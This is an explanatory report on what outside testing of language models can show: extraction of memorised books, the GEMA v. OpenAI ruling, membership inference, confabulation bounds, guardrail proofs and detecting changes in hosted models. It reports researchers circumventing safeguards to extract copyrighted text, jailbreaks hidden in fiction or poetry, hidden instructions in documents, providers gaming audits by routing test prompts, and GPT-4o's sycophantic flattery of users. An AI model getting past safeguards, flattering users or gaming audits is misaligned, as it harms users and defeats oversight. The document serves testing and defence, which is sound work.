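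Shorter matches can be very misleading. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The study counted any matching run of five words, such as "two cups on the table", and pooled matches from about 100 times as much text as the book contained. If a phrase appeared six times in the book, a single match counted for all six. The study also found some matching passages of several hundred words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. But it didn't run the same test on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% was coincidence. Cooper published the criticism after people involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering them, asked about using the study as evidence.

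Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues show how to do the missing comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). They tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data and for about 1.8% of similar passages it had not seen. Predictable wording could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions.

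They turn this comparison into a test. The tester scores a suspected passage by how readily the model generates it, and does the same for N similar passages that the model cannot have seen. Then

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1).

With 99 unseen passages, the lowest possible value is 1%. The reasoning is similar to that behind the exposure score, but with real unseen passages in place of the alternative codes. The test also addresses the common mistake of giving the model the text and then counting its reappearance as extraction. When the researchers asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages, it repeated seen and unseen text equally often, so the test would find no evidence of memorisation.

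Passage probability allows finer distinctions because it doesn't depend on what the model happens to output in one run. Even if a model gives every token a 90% chance, the probability of a 50-token passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A much higher probability is a strong sign of memorisation. If a passage has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A passage with a probability of 0.1% would probably not appear in ten attempts, but it has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000.

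### What the extraction studies found

Carlini and colleagues published the original study of extraction from large language models in 2021. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from the model behind ChatGPT. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text the model had probably seen, and the longest match was just over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Extracting books from production language models*.

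Copyright cases usually concern particular works, so an average extraction rate is of limited use. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured extraction one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

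Most of the models memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two books was in passages that reached a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the developer of Llama.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
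|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample of Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it also generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. A provider could therefore truthfully report a low average even if its model contained several complete novels.

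The researchers checked their method on books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced a few passages from one of the books, but these were well-known quotations, including verses from the King James Bible. A match can therefore show that a model's training data contained the words without showing that it contained a particular book.

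Hosted models have safeguards that the open ones lack. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them on 13 books in August and September 2025, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 |
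| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began reciting the book on request. The other two did so only after the researchers circumvented their safeguards. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most runs on copyrighted books extracted 10% or less, but even GPT-4.1's 4% came to about 3,200 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025 and extracted nothing.

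Newer models have come out since, but the results show that a hosted model's safeguards could fail to stop it from reproducing most of a book.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

The result of an extraction test depends heavily on how the tester runs it. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to have memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when Cooper and Lemley's team supplied 50 tokens of context. With 800 tokens, the figure was nearly 80%. Ahmed and colleagues also extracted more from GPT-4.1 in a second, more intensive round of tests than in their main one. In both cases, the first test missed text the model had memorised.

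A model can also memorise text that no practical number of attempts would extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that, for 50-token passages from books, a generation probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, was enough to distinguish memorised text from text that Llama 3.1 70B had never seen. At a thousand attempts a second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would take about three billion years to appear, on average. They therefore call text "extractable" only if it passes the test for memorisation and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

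A useful record of an extraction test includes the number of attempts as well as the matches. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that for many works, a single exact match of 50 tokens might come with hundreds of outputs that don't match. A tester who stopped early would probably find no copying, and reporting only the match would make copying look routine.

If the insurer tries 500 times to extract a repair manual and gets nothing, it should record the methods, the model version and the number of attempts. It cannot conclude from this that the model did not memorise the manual, still less that the provider never trained on it. Membership inference is a separate, statistical method for estimating whether a given text was in the training data.

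### Building a filter for copied text

The insurer can at least stop some copied text from reaching customers. It can build a filter in four steps:

1. Collect the protected texts to compare against.
2. Remove capitals and punctuation, cut each text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and store them in an index.
3. Look up every eight-word run from a new draft in the index, and join overlapping matches into longer ones.
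4. Hold the draft if a joined match reaches the threshold.

Small edits can defeat a filter that looks only for exact matches. If someone changes every twentieth word of a 120-word paragraph, the longest exact match is 19 words, and a 40-word threshold misses it. Ahmed and colleagues addressed this by joining matches that were no more than two words apart and lined up in both texts. The paragraph then counts as a single match of 114 words.

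The insurer could choose the threshold by running the filter on 100 drafts with planted copies and 1,000 drafts that staff have checked. The numbers below are invented but follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Copied drafts missed | Clean drafts held |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 2 of 100 | 180 of 1,000 |
| 40 words | 15 of 100 | 6 of 1,000 |
| 100 words | 55 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 |

A 10-word threshold would wrongly hold many letters because insurers use similar phrases and quote the same laws. The insurer can reduce these false alarms by listing wording that anyone may use. It then has to decide whether catching the last few copies is worth the extra legal review.

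The researchers' 37-word standard is a poor guide to this decision because they need a match long enough to rule out coincidence, whereas the insurer wants to avoid sending out protected text, however it got into the draft. The chorus of a song can be much shorter than 37 words, so an insurer that used the assistant to write advertisements might want a lower threshold for lyrics than for policy wordings.

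Whatever the threshold, a filter leaves the model unchanged, so any memorised text stays in the weights.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has treated memorised text in a model's weights as a copyright problem in itself. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine German artists. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions. Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, reports that the parties disagreed about memorisation and reproduction, but not about the use of the lyrics in training.

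On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The outputs counted both as copies and as evidence of what the models contained. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. Storing the lyrics as probability values made no difference, because they could still be retrieved. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found reproduction in the model as well as in the answers. An output filter could have prevented only the copies in the answers.

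German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception covered preparing training material, but not the memorised copies in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court said simple prompts do not shift liability to the user.

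The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to disclose its use of them and the resulting profits. It held the company liable for damages and left the amount for later. It rejected GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. That day, the Regional Court also ruled largely for GEMA in a case against the AI music company Suno over six songs, a decision that wasn't final either. Suno denied directly copying the songs but admitted using one of them, "Forever Young", during development.

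Unlike most outside testers, GEMA did not have to prove from the outputs alone that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Deployers have reason to follow the appeal as well. The law firm Härting warns in *GEMA wins against OpenAI* that companies using AI systems can also face injunctions and claims for damages.

### Why a match does not settle infringement

Two results from Ahmed and colleagues show that a match score alone cannot settle whether an output infringes copyright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby*, but the novel is in the public domain in the United States, where anyone may copy it. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, which is still under copyright, but its output used the book's characters and followed parts of its plot. Copyright can protect more than exact wording.

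A court may also have to decide whether the copied part was substantial, whether the user had a licence and whether an exception applies. In the United States, the main exception is fair use. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American rulings that found training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the writers who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Extraction tests could supply such evidence in a later case, but the court would still have to decide what it meant in law.

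How the tester obtained the text may affect who is liable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the copy, and weaker when somebody ran thousands of prompts to get it. They also doubt that class actions suit claims about memorisation, because the amount memorised varies so much between books, even those by the same author.

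When the insurer's filter sends a match to the legal team, the record should therefore include the prompt, the full output and the matching source. It should also show whether any of the insurer's own documents contained the passage, because the assistant may have copied it from there rather than from its training data.

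## Formal results on what outside tests cannot show

Suppose two providers train models on the same 10,000 books. One licensed the books, and the other downloaded pirated copies that match the originals word for word. If the providers use the same software and settings, both models will respond to every prompt in the same way. An outside test uses only those responses, so it is equally likely to pass either model, however many prompts it includes. Outputs therefore can't reveal whether a provider acquired its books lawfully, and neither can the weights, which would also be identical.

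The same argument applies to anything else that leaves the outputs unchanged, such as whether the electricity for training came from coal or wind. It doesn't rule out testing whether a text was in the training data at all, because training on a text changes a model at least slightly, and a test might detect the change.

### Membership inference

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied the basic problem. A tester has a record and can query a model, and wants to know whether the record was in the model's training data. With a language model, the usual starting point is the loss, which measures how unpredictable the model finds a text:

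loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where each p is a token's probability given the text before it. A low loss may mean that the model trained on the text, but a standard insurance clause would have a low loss anyway. Stronger tests therefore subtract the model's loss from that of a reference model that never saw the text. The tester flags the text if the difference is above a cut-off.

A flag means little unless the tester knows the false positive rate, the share of texts outside the training data that the test flags. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. If the test flags 60% of those 100 and 5% of the other 900, it produces 60 correct flags and 45 wrong ones.

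| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 855 |

Only 60 of the 105 flags, or about 57%, are correct. That share would rise to about 87% if the false positive rate were 1% and fall to 40% if it were 10%. The publisher also needs a good estimate of how many of its articles were in the training data, which is what it was trying to find out.

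### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

The false positive rate of a membership inference test is the chance that it would flag a text as training data if the provider had trained the model without that text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the provider can establish this rate for a finished commercial model. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model many times without the text and counting how often the test flags it. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and even if they did, retraining a large model would cost too much.

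Researchers have also tried to estimate the false positive rate by running the test on articles published after the model's training ended, since any flag must be false. But newer articles mention newer events, so they may be less predictable to the model than older articles, even if it trained on neither. The test could then be detecting an article's age rather than whether the model trained on it.

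Choosing articles from just before and just after the training cut-off reduces that problem but creates others. The method works only for articles from a short period, and the provider may have last copied the source before then. If a model's cut-off is February 2023 but its provider last copied a website in 2022, the training data will contain none of the site's articles from early 2023. A test of those articles would find nothing, even if the model had trained on thousands of older ones.

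An author could instead test whether a model trained on a published book by comparing the book with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia discusses the books. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

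The formal results are about what outside tests can prove, so a suspicious test result could still be a good reason to ask a provider for its records. How much suspicion it justifies depends on how well the test works in cases where researchers already know the answer.

### What the experiments found

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and compared training texts with texts from the same sources that were left out of training. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, no test scored above 0.6 except on computer code.

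They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training articles. The best score on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model was the same. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies reporting scores of about 0.8 had also relied on date cut-offs. Simple classifiers that did not use the model beat the published tests on several datasets built with such cut-offs, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026).

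Duan and colleagues also found that randomly replacing even one token of a training text could make a test classify it as unseen, though nearly all of its content was in the training data. A publisher that tested a slightly different edition might therefore wrongly conclude that the model was not trained on its book.

To find out whether the tests had done badly because they were too weak, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, far more than most testers could. Their test clearly did better than guessing, but its score stayed below 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

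The tests have not done much better in more recent work. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts that Pythia had processed before a certain point in training with texts it would process later. Both sets came from the same collection, so neither was systematically newer. No test scored significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Banaei and colleagues came closest to the experiment that Zhang and colleagues say outsiders can't run. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of initial training for a small version of OLMo 2, whose training recipe is public. During this training, they inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. Their reference was the original model, which was trained on almost exactly the same data without the inserted documents.

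Even with this reference, which no real tester would have, the score was 0.77 for documents inserted once. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. At those rates, the publisher with 100 articles in the training data would catch about four of them and wrongly flag nine others. Repetition made detection much easier. The test caught 79% of scientific papers inserted eight times, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

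Testing many documents together also helps, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024). In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted set. With a weaker but publicly available reference, 87 pairs were needed. A newspaper with a large archive is therefore better able to detect training on its documents than a patient worried about one medical record.

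The newspaper would still need closely matched articles that it knew the model had not seen. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar ones. That shift was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a paper. If the articles were poorly matched, the newspaper could mistake the model's familiarity with a subject for training on a particular document.

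### Markers published before training

Random markers avoid the problem because whoever plants them knows what the alternatives were. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit code to each article. After a provider releases a model, the site ranks the N possible codes, as in the exposure test for the insurer's old letters. If it counts a rank of k or better as a positive result, then

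false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N.

If there are a billion possible codes and the true code is among the 10 million most predictable to the model, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The site doesn't need to know anything else about the training data, but it must have chosen the code at random, and the choice must not have influenced other pages that the model trained on. A meaningless string hidden in a page's source should meet that last condition, although a provider that strips out hidden text would also remove the string.

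The insurer could use such codes to check its provider's promise not to train on customers' prompts. It would put random codes in prompts about invented customers. When the next model came out, it would rank the codes by how probable the model made them, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. A high rank would be strong evidence that the provider had broken its promise, but a low rank would be only weak evidence that the provider had kept it, because a single appearance in training leaves so little trace.

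Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a watermark. A publisher uses a secret random key to favour certain tokens (words or parts of words) in its text, then checks whether a model's output favours the same ones. In their example, a passage contains 28 favoured tokens when about nine would be expected by chance. The second is extraction of a long, distinctive passage that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance. All of these methods can show that a model trained on a text, but not whether the provider had a licence for it.

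### A lower bound on confabulation

Deployers who cannot see a model's training data are also limited in what theory can tell them about its false answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models must confabulate at a certain rate even if all their training data is true.

The result applies to calibrated models and concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. A model is calibrated here if the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

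If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose facts appear only once estimates how often real text will state a fact that wasn't in the training data. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for unseen facts. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the plausible false ones, which are far more numerous, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

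For a training set of n documents with at most one fact each, let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. In the simplest version of the bound, with at least 99% probability over possible training sets,

confabulation rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n.

Suppose M is 20%, miscalibration is 2%, there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and n is a million. The model must then confabulate at least

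20% − 2% − 0.03% − 0.7% ≈ 17.3%

of the time when it generates statements of this kind.

The bound also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without such an assumption, the bound gives no information once the training set is large enough. The original version covers neither prompts nor answers such as "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues later extended it to both.

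The insurer can't calculate this bound for its assistant, because finding M means counting facts in the provider's training data. Miscalibration is also hard to measure, because it depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unobservable in practice, according to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The insurer can use the result to choose test questions, by including more about obscure facts than famous ones, but it still has to measure the error rate itself.

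Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that confabulation is inevitable. Further training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. If miscalibration in the example rose above about 19%, the bound would no longer require any confabulation. They also find no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times in its training data, and no clear statistical reason for it to contradict a document it has been given. The insurer's assistant answers from the customer's policy, so a vendor could not use this theorem to excuse a misquoted clause.

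### Why no model can answer every question

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion that doesn't depend on calibration or training data. They define a "ground truth" as a rule that gives one correct output for every input, and count a model as hallucinating if it departs from that rule even once. They show that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is a ground truth that every model on the list gets wrong somewhere.

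The proof builds the ground truth from the models' own answers. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model B | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | No | No | **No** |
| Correct answer, by construction | No | Yes | Yes |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the bold answer above it, so Model A is wrong on the first question, Model B on the second and Model C on the third. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, including every version of a model during training, so more training doesn't help. A slightly different construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

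A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but they make up a vanishing share of whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of argument in reply to Xu and colleagues, as its title indicates. Their theorem doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask.

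Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database of checked answers and a calculator could avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering only the questions it covers and saying "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Xu and colleagues count any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, and that normally includes "I don't know". The insurer, by contrast, already counts refusals separately from wrong answers.

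Such a system could be useless if it declined nearly every question, so the insurer still needs its limit on refusals. Chaturvedi and colleagues sensibly conclude from the two theorems that organisations should manage confabulation instead of waiting for a new model to eliminate it, and that efforts to reduce it aren't futile.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST publicised a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails, such as filters, policies and monitoring, can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

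The main theorem assumes that prompts can be any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that the policy forbids infinitely many prompts. The last assumption is reasonable because an attacker can always add harmless words to a forbidden prompt. The theorem also assumes that the guardrails act as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify.

The proof then goes as follows:

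1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many shorter programs, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, then output that prompt.
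3. The search program has to contain the number n, but that takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, it takes 20. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. A program of at most n bits would then have output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even when it is true.

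The proof shows that any fixed checker will fail to prove some truths about forbidden prompts, but those truths concern how long a computer program must be to output a prompt. The checker could block a prompt without being able to prove this length.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite rule to which the theorem applies, yet no attacker can get past it. Proving that every *useful* system has a weakness would require a further step connecting program length to what the guardrails let through.

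Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, and correctly notes that no organisation could test every prompt that fits. This obstacle is practical rather than logical, because the set of prompts is finite and one enormous list could in principle sort them all correctly. Neither version provides a method of attack, an estimate of how many successful attacks exist or a measure of how hard they are to find.

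NIST recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one succeeds, and limiting the damage from those that get through. The aim is to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. Experience supports this advice better than the theorem does. Vassilev describes attackers who hide requests in fiction, poetry or pictures made of keyboard characters, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

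*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026) deals more directly with safety. It proves a theorem about a gatekeeper that reads an AI agent's plan before allowing it to run. One plan is "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe", which is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. A finite set of rules can't settle every such case. Setting a time limit makes each case decidable in principle, but a checker that is always right will need nearly all of that time for some plans.

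However, the gatekeeper only needs a set of plans it can check that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can reject all other plans without deciding whether they are safe.

The insurer could use this approach against hidden instructions in repair estimates. Its software could let the assistant mark a claim as urgent only when the customer's own form reports an emergency from a short list. The software would not have to recognise every possible instruction, because none hidden in an estimate could move a claim up the queue. Some real emergencies would appear only in the estimate and have to wait for a person to notice them, so the insurer should count these cases.

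## Field evidence: deployed systems, pilots and interviews

The insurer's list of emergencies changes only when the insurer edits it, but the hosted model behind the assistant can change without the insurer doing anything. A new filter, new hidden instructions or a switch to lower numerical precision can make last month's test result out of date, even if the model keeps the same name.

### How hosted models have changed

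*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) documented the problem early on by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-3.5 got better at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code.

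The paper's first draft reported a much steeper fall on the prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in that test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The test therefore couldn't show whether the model's ability to identify primes had changed, only that its usual answer had.

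Even a change in a model's usual wording can cause problems for a deployer. The insurer's software looks up each clause that an answer cites. If a new version of the model writes "section 4(2)" where the old one wrote "clause 4.2", the software may start blocking correct answers.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed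 the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

A deployer that tested the affected service once a month could have missed the whole episode. If it had tested on 26 April, its results would have described a model that was gone within days.

Many providers let deployers request a dated version of a model, which should keep the same weights until the provider retires it. The insurer should use one if it can, though the filters around the model may still change. A contract can require the provider to give notice of changes, but the insurer also needs a way to detect unannounced ones.

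### Detecting a change from outside

Reading a few answers is a poor way to detect a change, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare two whole collections of answers. The tester sends the same prompts several times to a reference copy of the model and to the hosted service, then calculates

difference = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service),

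where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Similarity can be as simple as the share of positions at which both answers have the same character. If the average is 0.60 within the reference answers, 0.58 within the service's answers and 0.50 between the two groups, the difference is 0.18. If both groups came from the same model, it should be close to zero.

To find out whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a difference at least that large, the p-value is about 1%.

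With an average of ten answers per prompt, the method typically had about a 77% chance of detecting the alterations the researchers tried. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. Different software settings can also change a model's answers, so this result doesn't establish that the eleven services were worse or that anyone had cheated.

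A dishonest provider is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Tests that used only the text of the answers worked poorly when the substitute was a lower-precision copy of the same model, or when the provider sent it only some requests. Token probabilities helped, but many services don't supply them. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the real model, so a deployer should mix its test prompts with ordinary traffic.

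Partial substitution is difficult to detect because it changes the overall error rate only slightly. If the real model makes errors in 2% of cases, the substitute makes errors in 4%, and the provider sends the substitute a tenth of the requests, the overall error rate rises only to 2.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the insurer would need to check about 81,000 cases for errors before the change and another 81,000 after it.

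Substitution is a particular concern with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow" services used in 187 academic papers and audited three of them. These services claim to pass customers' requests on to well-known models. In 45.8% of the identity tests, a service's answers did not match the characteristic behaviour of the model it claimed to offer. An insurer that buys its assistant through a software vendor should therefore find out who runs the model.

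### The insurer's repeat test

The insurer doesn't have the weights of its hosted model, but it can save a set of the assistant's answers on the day the assistant passes its tests and compare later answers with them. A difference shows only that something has changed, so people still have to grade the answers to find out whether the assistant has become worse.

Suppose 2% of draft letters contain an unsupported statement, and the insurer accepts this because staff read every draft. It wants to know if the rate doubles. For two separate random samples, the number of letters needed in each is roughly

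n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Rise in the error rate | Letters needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | about 3,820 |
| From 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| From 2% to 6% | about 370 |
| From 2% to 10% | about 135 |

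With 400 letters in each period, the insurer would detect a doubling of the error rate less than 40% of the time. The 3/n bound doesn't apply here because it puts an upper limit on the error rate from a single sample with no errors, while the insurer is comparing two rates that are both uncertain.

Testing both versions on the same claims can reduce the number of claims needed. If the new version repeats all the old errors and adds as many again, about 390 claims are enough. If it fixes half the old errors but introduces enough new ones to reach 4%, the insurer needs about 780. But a fixed set of claims becomes outdated. If a new type of home battery starts catching fire next winter, the set will contain no claims about it, so the insurer also needs fresh samples of its current work.

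The insurer could combine three tests:

| Test | When | Cases | Result that leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | Every day | 25 fixed prompts, ten answers each | A difference from the saved answers with a p-value below 0.1%; staff run the next test |
| Is the new version worse? | After any announced or detected change | 800 past claims, under both versions | A clear rise in errors; the insurer returns to the old version if it can, or a second person checks every letter |
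| Is the work getting worse? | Every month | 1,140 recent letters | A clear rise over the baseline; staff mark a second sample before they change anything |

The daily test needs a strict cut-off because it runs so often. At the usual 5% level, a model that never changed would cause about 18 false alarms a year. At 0.1%, it would cause one about every three years. The monthly test has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the monthly results were independent, an unchanged assistant would have roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm about a rise each year. Staff mark a second sample for this reason.

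Marking more than a thousand letters a month is a lot of work, so the insurer may again want to use a judge model. But a hosted judge can change too. If its specificity (the share of good letters it passes) fell from 95% to 93%, the share of letters it flagged would rise by about two percentage points, even if the assistant hadn't changed. The insurer can guard against this by giving the judge the same few hundred human-marked letters each month.

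The test schedule also limits how long a problem can last. If the insurer sends 10,000 letters a month, a rise in the share of faulty drafts from 2% to 4% can add about 200 faulty drafts before the next monthly test. Testing more often helps the insurer most when staff catch few of these errors.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

A field test from the 2026 US midterm elections shows how much can depend on which version of a product the testers use. Gardner (2026) announced interim results from a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. A company called Dewey Digital ran the study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. The company had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, using the exact wording of common Google searches.

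In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were out of date or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Results differed widely between products. Claude's voting answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, the products refused, returned an error message or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A test that scored only the answers people received would have missed that gap.

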